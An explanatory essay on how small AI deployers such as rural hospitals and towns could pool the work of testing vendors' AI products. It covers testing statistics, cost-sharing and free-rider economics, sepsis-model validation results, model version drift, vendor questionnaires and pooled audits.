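# Pooled Evaluation Bodies for Small Deployers of AI

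## Why small buyers of AI struggle to check their vendors alone

A pooled evaluation body is an organization in which several buyers of AI systems share the work of testing vendors' products. Its members may also use the results to press for changes together. Such a body matters most to organizations too small to run these tests themselves, such as rural hospitals, small towns and school districts. They now buy AI for jobs ranging from writing up doctors' visits to answering residents' questions.

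Suppose a rural hospital with 25 beds gets its electronic health record (the software in which staff keep patients' charts) from a company that also offers an add-on for scoring every inpatient's risk of suddenly getting worse. The accuracy figure in the brochure comes from large hospitals elsewhere. To learn whether the score works on its own patients, the hospital needs data, skilled people, access to the product and time, and it is probably short of all of them.

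A radiologist at a Swedish hospital, interviewed for *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, recalled that staff reviewed between a hundred and a thousand local cases before they put an AI system into use. A 25-bed hospital can probably find a thousand old charts, but few of them will record a bad outcome. If 20 of those 1,000 patients deteriorated and the model flagged 16 of them, its hit rate would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 58 to 92 percent. The hospital could not tell an excellent product from a mediocre one, and another thousand charts would add only 20 or so more patients who deteriorated.

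A small buyer also needs someone who knows what to measure. Five radiology societies, in their joint statement *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, call testing on local data essential and lay out a five-step check for imaging tools. The first step is to calculate the positive and negative predictive values, which are the shares of the model's positive and negative results that are correct. Another step is to count the scans where the model flagged disease but the radiologist's report didn't mention it, then divide by the number of reports that do mention it. This ratio estimates how much a radiologist using the model could improve on a radiologist alone, if someone rereads the disputed scans to see whether the model was right. A hospital with one visiting radiologist will struggle to find time for this work.

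The cost of checking an AI tool is hard to estimate. One American institution spent $220,000 to develop, validate and integrate a single tool for spotting patients at high risk of dialysis, according to *Machine Learning in Health Care*, an appraisal from 2019. That sum includes building the tool, so checking a bought one should cost much less. Still, most local governments in Michigan have annual operating budgets of under $1 million, according to a spring 2025 survey by the University of Michigan's Center for Local, State, and Urban Policy (2026).

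Towns face a similar problem with different products. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) lists resident-facing chatbots, license plate readers, gunshot detectors, school bus routing and automated police reports among the systems city governments use. The paper also explains why an ordinary software review misses much of what can go wrong. Programmers write conventional software rule by rule and can in principle make it accurate by design, but a machine-learning model derives its rules from data, and even its makers cannot fully predict its outputs. To learn how a model behaves in a given town, a buyer has to test it on that town's cases. Very little official guidance reaches a town with 800 residents, a part-time mayor and no IT staff, according to the Route Fifty commentary *While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own* (2026).

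### Deployers, vendors and the bodies between them

The hospital and the town in these examples are deployers, organizations that use an AI system in their own work, usually one bought from another company, the vendor. The vendor's product often runs on a general model built by an upstream developer such as OpenAI or Google. A deployer normally has a contract only with the vendor, so it has to take complaints about the underlying model to the vendor, which may be unable to fix the fault.

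Here, "evaluation" means any structured check of a product, from reading a vendor's questionnaire answers to running tests on real data. "Local validation" means testing the product on the deployer's own data, settings and users. People in the field use "evaluation" for both, which makes some of the statistics below look better than they are.

Knowledge about a product is split between its vendor and its buyer. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early-warning systems sold to educational institutions, observes that the vendor knows the training data and what the model optimizes for, while the institution knows its students, how much advising it can offer and what it owes them in fairness. According to the study, the procurement contract prevents each side's knowledge from informing the other's decisions.

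A pooled evaluation body works for the deployers' side of that contract. A regulator can legally bind vendors without their agreement, whereas a pooled body has only the money, data and buying decisions that its members contribute. A certifier hired by the vendor may run the same tests, but the vendor pays it and can switch to another certifier. Purchasing clubs are the easiest to confuse with a pooled body because they also bring together many small buyers. Hospital group purchasing organizations, for instance, negotiate supply contracts for their members and are funded mainly by fees from vendors. But a club that looks only at price could negotiate a 20 percent discount on a product that does not work. Real organizations mix these roles, and full examples of a pooled body are scarce. The Coalition for Health AI, an American group, planned a network of testing laboratories but later abandoned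 it.

### How many small buyers test at all

The best national figures come from hospitals. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analyzed answers from 2,425 acute-care hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. About 65 percent used predictive models, according to *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025). Of those hospitals, 61 percent had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44 percent for bias, meaning whether the models work worse for some groups of patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that testing was more common at hospitals that had higher margins, belonged to larger systems or had built their own tools. Nong points out that poorer and rural hospitals tend to buy off-the-shelf models, which are designed for patients who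 may be very different from theirs, and are also less likely to test them.

A hospital that skips testing may still be able to test. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists several possible reasons from Nong's team for not testing: cost, missing technical skills, underestimating the harm, having no financial reason to test, and believing that nobody requires it. A shared testing body would help with the cost and the skills, but would do little for a hospital that sees no need to test.

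The results were similar a year later. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the 2024 round of the survey, which covered 2,174 hospitals. They looked at whether hospitals checked accuracy on local data, checked bias on local data, and monitored models after they went live. Among hospitals with predictive models, 46.7 percent did all three for most or all of their models. Another 32.6 percent did none of the three for most of their models, though some of them may test a few. Of this second group, 28 percent already had generative AI, which writes text, running inside their health records. The hospitals reported these practices themselves, and only about half of those that received the survey answered it. Hospitals that test carefully have more reason to answer, so the true rates of testing could well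 be lower.

Since then the amount of AI to test has grown quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share the year before. Hospitals that used AI reported an average of about nine uses each. Of the hospitals that used generative AI, 85 percent got at least some of it from third-party developers. Critical access hospitals, a federal category of very small and mostly remote hospitals, were less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive models but about as likely to use generative ones. So the smallest hospitals are now adopting generative AI too, and each may have several products to check.

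A recent survey of health system leaders gives a far more encouraging figure. The Center for Connected Medicine, part of the Pittsburgh health system UPMC, and KLAS Research, a health technology research firm, found that 92 percent of organizations evaluate third-party AI tools before deploying them, as UPMC (2026) announced in August. The sample was 25 executives according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, or 27 health systems according to Pennic's *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (2026). Because the respondents lead health systems, their answers are a poor guide to what happens at a lone 25-bed hospital. "Evaluate" also included anything from formal test cases to limited pilots. Only 11 of the 25 executives said they had a data platform or other environment in which to test outside products, and some said that testing is hard when the AI sits inside a vendor's platform. UPMC also has an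 interest in the subject, since it has built its own platform for testing AI, called Ahavi, and UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) presents the survey's findings alongside an invitation to contact the Ahavi team. Even so, if fewer than half of these executives have somewhere to run a test, small independent hospitals are unlikely to be better equipped.

No study of local government is as large as the hospital surveys. The most detailed is *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. The sample leans toward large cities, and even a "small" city in it could have almost 200,000 residents. Yet these cities also struggled to check their vendors. A privacy specialist described asking vendors for performance metrics and having no idea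 whether the answers were good. Vendors cited intellectual property when cities asked for basic facts, and several cities failed to get accuracy figures broken down by demographic group. Cities had to sign the contract before they could access a product behind the vendor's paywall, and some employees regretted the terms once harms appeared. When one department wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system still worked, the vendor supplied neither results nor advice, and staff had to devise their own measures.

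Those interviews suggest that missing expertise is only part of the problem. In one city, where a rule made AI review compulsory, the IT director refused a purchase after the vendor told her that basic performance information was proprietary. Reviewers in other cities lacked the authority to refuse. Much AI also never passes through a formal purchase. It comes in as a free tool, a small charge on a purchasing card or a new feature in software the city already has, and a test report is of little use if nobody reads it before the tool goes live.

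*AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) draws on responses from 35 people, mostly senior staff from Pennsylvania townships and boroughs of 5,000 to 20,000 people. The sample is self-selected, and the paper does not present it as nationally representative. Half of the respondents named lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to responsible adoption, compared with 38 percent who named budgets, and most had no policy on generative AI. They most wanted basic training and information about what neighboring governments were doing. Formal reports and written guidance ranked well below these. This matters for planning a pooled body for towns like these, since their staff may not read a technical test report.

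### The argument for pooling, in five premises

Participants told Johnson and colleagues that they would like outsiders to check AI systems for them, for instance through a certification program. Sharma and Adler (2024), in *The Power of the Collective Purse*, argued for joint bargaining. Their example was the GovAI Coalition, a network of American public agencies founded in 2023 that writes common requirements for AI vendors. State and local governments spent about $1.3 trillion on procurement in 2019, compared with $586 billion for the federal government, so together they should be able to demand things that no single town can, although AI is only a small part of that spending. Sharma and Adler acknowledged that the approach depends on assumptions nobody had fully tested.

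Spelled out, and widened to take in hospitals and schools, the case rests on five premises.

1. Small deployers cannot test adequately alone. Perhaps they can, or soon will, if testing tools become simple enough for a town clerk to run. A pooled body would then save its members some money and do little else for them. And if the real obstacle is that nobody asks for tests, a legal duty or an insurer's demand would achieve more than a shared laboratory.

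2. One test can serve many buyers. Imagine a test that costs $100,000 and 40 hospitals that split the bill. If the whole result carries over from one hospital to the next, each pays $2,500. If each hospital must redo $80,000 of the work on its own patients, each pays $80,500, and pooling has saved less than a fifth. Members who skipped the local part would also be trusting a verdict about somebody else's patients.

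3. A shared body can get better evidence than the vendor's own statements. Those statements are weak on their own, as Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, found for the GovAI Coalition's vendor questionnaire. But if vendors refuse a group the same things that they refuse a single town, the body ends up as a library of sales material. That might save members some reading time, and it would leave them knowing no more about whether the products work.

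4. Members acting together can make vendors act on the findings. This is leverage, the ability to make a vendor do something it would not otherwise have done. A body without it could still help members choose between products, much as a consumer magazine does. It would be of less use to a hospital already tied to one health record company, which would learn of a flaw in its software and have no practical way to get it fixed.

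5. The body can stay independent of the vendors. Failure here does more damage than failure anywhere else on the list. A hospital that believes a misleading brochure makes one mistake, and it knows who wrote the brochure. A pooled body that has come to favor vendors passes the same mistake to every member, under the buyers' own name, and some of those members will have dropped whatever checks they used to make for themselves.

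## Which parts of a test can be shared and which must be repeated locally

Pooling saves money only on work that members would otherwise duplicate. Let F be the cost of work one team can do for all members, L the cost of work each member must do itself, and n the number of members sharing F. Each member pays F/n + L, while an organization that tests alone pays F + L.

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $200,000, L is $10,000 and 40 hospitals take part. Each hospital pays $5,000 for the shared work and $10,000 for its local work, a total of $15,000, compared with $210,000 if it tested alone. Adding 360 more hospitals would only reduce each hospital's total to $10,500, because new members don't reduce L. On cost alone, a pool therefore gains little from growing beyond a few dozen members and much more from lowering L.

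Only members that use the product count toward n. If 5 of the 40 hospitals use it, those five owe $50,000 each unless the other 35 subsidize them. Since a hospital may use AI in about nine ways, a pooled body would have to choose what to test first, and a member with unusual software might get little for its dues.

Real figures for F and L are hard to find. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* (2026), a paper on children's imaging, notes that there is no known comprehensive published analysis of what AI costs from first evaluation to later monitoring. It cites one estimate of $425,000 per tool over five years, but that covers labor and service fees as well as any testing. The cost of expert graders is easier to estimate. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) reports that graders were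 paid $9.17 for each assessment of a model's answer. At that rate, grading 1,000 answers would cost about $9,200, though American specialists would surely charge more.

### Who pays once the results are public

A finished test report costs almost nothing to copy. If the body publishes it, the report becomes a public good, because one reader's use doesn't reduce another's and nobody can shut out readers who haven't paid. If only members can see it, it is a club good. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, traces the idea of club goods to a 1965 article by the economist James Buchanan, who was interested in groups that share the cost of something and limit access to those who pay. Essential Scholars (2023) explain it with a swimming pool, where each new member lowers everybody else's share of the cost, up to some best size for the club. Extra readers don't crowd a test report as swimmers crowd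 a pool, but the people who write the reports can still have a long queue of requests.

If a pooled body publishes its test results, its members may be tempted to stop paying dues. The economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group have little reason to pay for a benefit they will receive anyway, since one member's dues are unlikely to decide whether the group succeeds. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, gives the example of a farmer who gains from a tariff whether or not he supports the farm organization that lobbied for it.

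In the 40-hospital example, a hospital that quits saves $5,000 and can still read every report. If half the members quit for this reason, the remaining 20 each owe $10,000 for the shared work and $10,000 for their own local work, while those who left pay only for their local work. Quitting now saves $10,000, twice as much as before, so the next hospital has more reason to leave. If only ten stay, each owes $20,000 for the shared work alone. If hospitals keep leaving, the pool may eventually produce no reports.

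Olson thought groups could escape this in two ways. They can be small enough that each member's contribution visibly matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's similar point that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand people can't. A dozen hospitals in one region might also cooperate, while thousands of small towns probably would not. Groups can also offer something that only contributors get, which Olson called a selective incentive. Professional associations, for instance, give their members publications, referrals and insurance.

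Help with the local work is an obvious candidate for such an incentive. Anyone can copy a report, but an analyst who spends two days with one hospital's records can't help another hospital during that time. So the evaluation body could publish its general findings and charge for help in applying them. That would at least tie its income to a service that members would lose if they quit.

Keeping all the results private would give members more reason to pay dues, but outsiders could not check the body's work and a town too poor to join would learn nothing. A compromise is to give members the results six months before the public. This works less well for products that change every few months, because the public would often get a report on a version no longer in use.

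Small deployers can sometimes get tests without a pooled body. Olson noted that the member of a group who wants something most may pay for it even if the others don't, which leaves the smaller members with no reason to contribute. University hospitals have published several tests they ran of a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a 25-bed hospital can read the findings for free. But the university hospitals tested the model on their own patients, so the findings may not hold for the smaller hospital's patients.

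### Why the same alarm is right more often in one hospital than in another

Suppose a model flags 80 percent of patients who have a condition (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90 percent of those who don't (its specificity). In a hospital where 10 percent of patients have the condition, 1,000 patients include 100 cases. The model flags 80 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so about 47 percent of its 170 alarms are true. In a hospital where only 2 percent have the condition, the model flags 16 of 20 cases and 98 of 980 healthy patients, so about 14 percent of its alarms are true. The model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both hospitals, but nurses at the second will answer about six false alarms for every real one.

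If prevalence were the only difference between hospitals, a pooled body could test once and give each member a corrected figure. With p for the share of patients who have the condition, the share of alarms that are true is

sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

Unfortunately sensitivity and specificity change between hospitals too, as the sepsis model shows.

Epic Systems, a large American seller of health record software, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system. The study's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't.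 An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.63. It missed 67 percent of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalizations.

Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Epic's reported figures as 0.76 to 0.83. Much of the dispute was over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use. A pooled body would have to settle such definitions before running any test, and its members might not all want the same ones.

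Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of this first version. The University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that it might be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. A small rural hospital could therefore have made a mistake either by rejecting the model because of Michigan's result or by trusting Epic's figures.

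Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's own figures, and it beat the old version at every site. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a lower average AUC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model, from a 2026 meta-analysis. Epic replied that most of the underlying studies had tested its first-generation models. Even so, more than 100 organizations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025.

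The better model's results still varied widely from site to site. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alarm threshold at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. Michigan would have missed more cases at Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more alarms at Michigan's. Between 13 and 26 percent of alarms were true, depending on the site.

These figures also allow a test of the prevalence correction. At Michigan, 13 percent of alarms were true and specificity was 83 percent. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, sepsis was less than half as common among the patients analyzed (1.8 percent against 4.1), so the formula with Michigan's sensitivity and specificity predicts that about 6 percent of MetroHealth's alarms would be true. The actual share was 20 percent, higher than Michigan's rather than lower, because MetroHealth's specificity was 96 percent.

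Each health system had tuned the model before using it, so the study in effect compared four variants and cannot show how an untuned copy would perform. None of the four health systems was an isolated rural hospital, which might have too few past cases for tuning. The sepsis model may also lose more accuracy at new sites than most models do. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2025) cites a review of deep-learning studies in which most models did worse on outside data, but only about a quarter of the studies found a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A good result from another site is therefore useful, as long as a hospital doesn't treat it as a forecast of its own results.

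In the study by Wong and colleagues, the four systems agreed on one definition of sepsis and one method, ran the analysis separately and exchanged results without exchanging patient data. Small hospitals could do the same and estimate the hit rate more precisely than each could alone, a benefit the cost formula leaves out. Forty hospitals with 20 cases each would have 800 between them, enough to narrow the margin of error around an 80 percent hit rate to about 77 to 83 percent. That average would still hide differences among the hospitals, so they should be of a similar kind.

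### Products that write text

Generative products add more ways for two buyers of the same software to get different results. Suppose two towns buy the same chatbot to answer residents' questions. If one connects it to the current zoning code and the other to a scan from 2019, the second town's chatbot will give outdated rules about garages. Changing the prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor or town writes for the model, can also change the answers. Users' habits also affect results, since a doctor who reads every AI-drafted note will catch errors that a hurried colleague signs.

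*Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) argues on these grounds that general-purpose models still need testing in each setting where people use them. How much local testing they need seems to depend on the task. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (2026) compared language models on reports from several hospitals. Performance patterns were fairly stable across hospitals for basic error detection and follow-up recommendations. Harder tasks, such as spotting nonstandard terms, were more sensitive to each center's vocabulary and report layout. A shared test could probably rule out models that fail the simple tasks, and members would then test the harder tasks on their own reports.

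The table sorts common tests by how far a shared answer is likely to carry.

| Question | Does a shared answer carry over? | Work left for the member |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider break in or pull out other customers' data? | Yes, for the same version and setup | Check its own accounts and permissions |
| Where does the vendor keep data, and does it train models on them? | Yes, under the same contract terms | Compare its contract with the tested one |
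| Does the product fail grossly, for example by inventing medications? | Mostly | Report any failures it sees |
| What share of alarms are true? | Partly, after adjusting for prevalence | Count true and false alarms in a trial run |
| Does it work worse for some groups of people? | Partly, after adjusting for the mix of people | Compare its own population with the test's |
| At what score should the alarm sound? | No | Choose a threshold from its own records |
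| Does it answer correctly from local documents? | No | Ask questions with known answers |
| Do staff notice its mistakes? | No | Watch people use it |

Even a very small organization can do some of the local work. A town clerk can put 50 common questions to a chatbot in an afternoon. A hospital with too few sepsis cases to measure how many the model misses can still run it silently for a month and count the alarms, which are much more frequent than cases. A body that supplied instructions for these checks would lower L, which helps members more than further recruiting does.

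### How long a verdict lasts

A test result describes one version of a product, and the vendor or the upstream developer can change the product the next day. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. These companies can change the model, its hidden instructions, its safety filters, the documents it searches or the rules for choosing which model answers a request. Only five of the nine documented a way for customers to stay on a fixed version. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it was serving was the one in its safety evaluation. From May 2024, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released several successive versions under the same model name.

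Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often such changes happen. They sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words or word fragments. A lasting shift in those probabilities meant that the model, or the software or hardware running it, had probably changed. They detected about 2.2 changes per service per year at the hosting company Fireworks, 1.3 at Microsoft's Azure and 0.8 at Chutes. Some of these may have made no difference to users, because the method can detect a single step of extra training.

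If every change required a full retest at the illustrative cost of $15,000, a hospital whose product changed twice in its first year would pay $45,000, including the initial test. Few small members could keep paying that much for one product, let alone nine.

A sensible body would therefore attach conditions to its verdicts and retest only what a change could affect. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition* (2026), a framework for AI dietary advice, accepts a partial retest only when the change is isolated and cannot alter clinical decision logic. A new model, a new prompt policy, different source documents or a different patient population means repeating the affected stages, and sometimes all of them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that the deployer automatically run a fixed set of tests on each update and block it if the results fall below a set standard. This works only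 if the deployer can stay on the old version in the meantime, and a town that buys a finished chatbot usually has to ask its vendor for that option.

*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026) distinguishes a vendor's updates from changes in the laboratory that uses the product, such as new analyzers or a different mix of patients. This distinction suggests how to divide monitoring after deployment, which has to be both shared and local. A vendor's update can reach every member at once, so one team can watch for updates and rerun the common tests. Each hospital has to watch for its own changes, because only its staff will know about them. Opening a cancer ward, for example, could be enough to make a sepsis model's results unreliable.

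### Whether cheaper tests make a central body unnecessary

In 2024 Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said he knew of no American health system that could do the validation AI needs, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*. One proposal at the time was a network of regional laboratories. Another approach is to give hospitals the tools to validate AI themselves. Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* reported that Epic released free software that year for testing AI models inside its record system. The software automates collecting and mapping data, which Epic calls the most time-consuming part of validation. The first release did not cover generative AI.

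Some tests now cost almost nothing. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of hourly checks on one model at 14 cents a year, compared with $146 to $332 for two older methods. The technique needs the model's word probabilities, and only 23 percent of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, provided them. It also detects only that something has changed, so someone still has to check whether the product got worse.

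Suppose test kits and automatic grading cut both costs in the example by 90 percent, to $20,000 for the shared work and $1,000 for the local work. A member of the 40-hospital pool would pay $1,500, and a hospital on its own would pay $21,000. Pooling would save each hospital $19,500 instead of $195,000, which is still a lot for a small town. If the shared work fell to $1,000, the saving would be less than $1,000, and attending the body's meetings could cost more than that.

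Costs won't fall equally for every part of a test, though. Software can extract records and grade thousands of answers, but people still have to decide what counts as sepsis, write the correct answers for a chatbot test and revise them when the rules change. Somebody also has to maintain the shared kit. Epic can afford to give its kit away because it sells the record system, but that leaves a seller of AI models in charge of the tool hospitals use to check them. A pooled body could maintain an independent kit and combine its members' results, with far fewer staff than a central laboratory would need.

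## What evidence a shared body can obtain from a vendor

Even if testing becomes cheap, the vendor still controls much of what a tester needs, including the product, records of earlier tests and details of each update. A pooled body that wants more than the vendor's own statements can seek five kinds of evidence: questionnaires, expert review of documents, audits on the vendor's premises, tests on members' data, and monitoring after deployment. The later kinds are generally stronger and more expensive, though a quick test of a chatbot can cost far less than an audit.

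### Questionnaires

With a questionnaire, the vendor does nearly all the work and doesn't have to give anyone access to anything. For example, more than 300 public organizations use the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for AI vendors.

Kuehnert and colleagues collected 39 sheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. They also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers separately scored the sheets on a three-point rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 meant partial disclosure and 3 meant substantive disclosure. They then settled their disagreements by discussion.

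Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 sheets scoring 3. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score on training data, and 22 got the lowest score on evaluation. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images." Ten sheets scored 2 on training data, usually because they named the type of data, such as public government webpages, without saying which governments the pages came from.

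The answers about performance were no better. Twenty-one sheets contained no results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Some vendors gave a number, such as 90 percent accuracy in internal testing, without describing the test. If that figure came from 50 questions, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 79 to 96 percent. If it came from 5,000, the range would be about 89 to 91 percent, but a buyer would still need to know whether the questions resembled its own. No vendor reported a test on public data, which an outsider could have repeated. One vendor answered the performance question by citing a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report, which might be useful to a town but doesn't show whether the reports were correct.

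The vendors had several reasons for writing so little. They expected competitors to obtain their answers through public records requests, which particularly worried small firms without legal staff. One vendor would not describe its methods because "that's our edge." The coalition also puts completed sheets in a searchable public registry, so some vendors saw the form mainly as advertising. The coalition's reviewers mostly check whether a sheet is complete and leave each agency to judge the quality of the answers.

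A vendor can answer a questionnaire truthfully but too vaguely to be useful. A pooled body could make this harder by asking for specific items, such as the number of test cases, the test date and the product version, and by recording which answers are missing. It could also promise confidentiality, which might persuade vendors to disclose more if they worry about competitors seeing their answers. That promise would be hard to keep if the body were a public agency, or if it sent copies of the answers to towns that must release their records on request.

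Still, Kuehnert and colleagues found that the sheets helped start conversations. If a vendor writes that it controls bias through human review, an agency can ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the model. A privacy specialist at one agency said a vendor had answered as well as it could because it trusted the agency and knew the questions weren't a trap. A town without technical staff may not know what to ask next, but a pooled body could ask once and pass the reply to every member. The researchers advised the coalition not to base its planned quality certification on the sheets alone, and suggested it help governments share their experiences as buyers.

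The study probably makes vendors look more open than they are, since all of its vendors had chosen to take part in the coalition or fill in its form. The scores also involve judgment, but the researchers partnered with the coalition's leaders, so they had little reason to mark its form harshly.

Hospitals have a more detailed list of questions. The Health AI Partnership, a network coordinated from Duke University, described its AI Vendor Disclosure Framework in the journal *NEJM AI*. Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework* lists its five areas:

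- what the system does and whom it affects
- its performance, biases, risks and regulatory status
- how the vendor secures, reuses and keeps data
- what installation requires, including the total cost of ownership
- what the vendor will do about support, monitoring and maintenance afterward

Mark Sendak, who helped develop the framework, said that the one-page summaries known as model cards suit clinicians but don't give purchasing staff enough detail. Sendak now runs Vega Health, a company building a marketplace for health AI, so he has a commercial interest in how hospitals choose products. The framework covers practical matters that a small hospital could easily overlook, such as how long installation takes. Its weakness, like the FactSheet's, is that the vendor writes the answers and nobody has to check them.

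### Expert review of documents

An expert reviewer reads the vendor's test reports, security certificates and contract terms and looks for gaps and contradictions. The review takes an expert's time but requires no patient data or running copy of the product. For example, an expert who read Epic's definition of sepsis for its prediction model could have objected to it before any hospital tested the model. Reviewing a report for forty hospitals takes one expert no more work than reviewing it for one.

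Schools in Australia and New Zealand already share a vendor review service called Safer Technologies for Schools. Vendors answer a standard set of questions on topics such as security, privacy and online safety, and assessors check the answers and supporting evidence. Education authorities can then use the result instead of each repeating the work. The answers mostly apply across schools, but a pass would be little evidence of whether an AI tutor marks essays correctly.

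Reviews of a whole company have a similar limit. URAC, an American health care accreditor, has a program for AI developers that covers regulatory compliance, contracting, data governance, risk analysis, training and transparency, according to Baker Donelson's *Responsible AI in Health Care*. A company could do well in all of these areas and still sell a model that raises too many false alarms in a rural hospital. Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies often rely on general security certificates, partly because no comparable certificate exists for how a model behaves.

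The easiest way for a vendor to defeat a document review is to choose which documents to send. If it ran six tests, it could send only the report with the best results. That report could be entirely accurate, and the reviewer may have no way to learn about the other five tests. A pooled body can ask the vendor to sign a statement that it has supplied the reports on every test from the past two years, so that leaving one out would at least make the statement false. Somebody would have to look through the vendor's files to check that statement.

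### Audits on the vendor's premises

In an audit, the buyers' own people choose which records to inspect and can question the vendor's staff. European banks have shared such audits for years. Many run important systems on computers rented from cloud companies such as Amazon, and regulators hold the banks responsible for the risks.

Even banks had difficulty getting access to the large cloud companies. A commentator in Computer Weekly said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft would not accept a demand for unrestricted access. Guidelines from the European Banking Authority, an EU supervisory agency, allowed two alternatives. A group of clients could appoint one auditor to visit for all of them, or a bank could rely on certificates and the vendor's internal audit reports. The cloud companies accepted these terms.

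EU law has since made the right to audit explicit. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). For technology that supports a firm's critical or important functions, the contract must give the firm or its chosen auditor unrestricted rights of access and inspection. Auditors may also copy relevant documents on site, and other contract terms may not impede these rights (EUR-Lex).

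A supplementary regulation from March 2024, also on EUR-Lex, requires a firm to assess whether the vendor agrees to audits, including on its premises, before signing a contract. Firms may pool their audits and technical tests, which can include simulated attacks. They may also use certificates and the vendor's own audit reports, but they can't rely on these alone over time. The European Central Bank takes the same position in its 2025 guidance and encourages joint audits, according to Jones Day's *New ECB Guide on Outsourcing Cloud Services to Cloud Service Providers* (2025).

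EIOPA's *DORA 252*, an answer from the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, allows several financial firms to have one auditor inspect a supplier they share. Each firm's management remains responsible for approving the auditor, the scope and the method, and each firm must keep the right to run its own audit. A pooled body for hospitals could copy this rule, so that a member with an unusual concern isn't bound by the group's decision.

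Much of this work goes through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a nonprofit association founded in 2017. It had more than 50 member institutions when it audited Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in 2023, according to AWS. Members agree on what to examine and how, and on a compensation scheme based on the work each does, according to BrightTALK's *Pooled audits*. In 2023 the auditors chose areas such as access rights, encryption, logging and the handling of software changes. They inspected samples of evidence through a secure online portal and at Amazon's offices in Arlington, Virginia, and interviewed Amazon's specialists.

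Some pooled audits are remote. *Earning customer trust through a pandemic* (Urbas, 2021), written for Google, reports that the group audited Google's cloud service entirely remotely during the pandemic. In a separate audit, 36 German insurers, which together hold over 63 percent of their national market, also audited Amazon remotely, according to AWS News' *AWS completes the second GDV community audit with participant insurers in Germany* (2026). Working remotely saves travel, but it gives auditors less chance to notice things that nobody offered to show them.

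The legal right to audit matters because it gives the vendor more to lose by refusing. A cloud company that turns away one town's auditor risks losing only that town, but one that denies audit rights to a European bank risks losing every financial firm that needs those rights for an important system. The law also stops a bank from trading the right away for a discount. Forty hospitals could ask for the same clause in their contracts, but the vendor could decline, and some of the hospitals would probably sign anyway. Pooling is therefore only part of the reason pooled audits have succeeded in finance.

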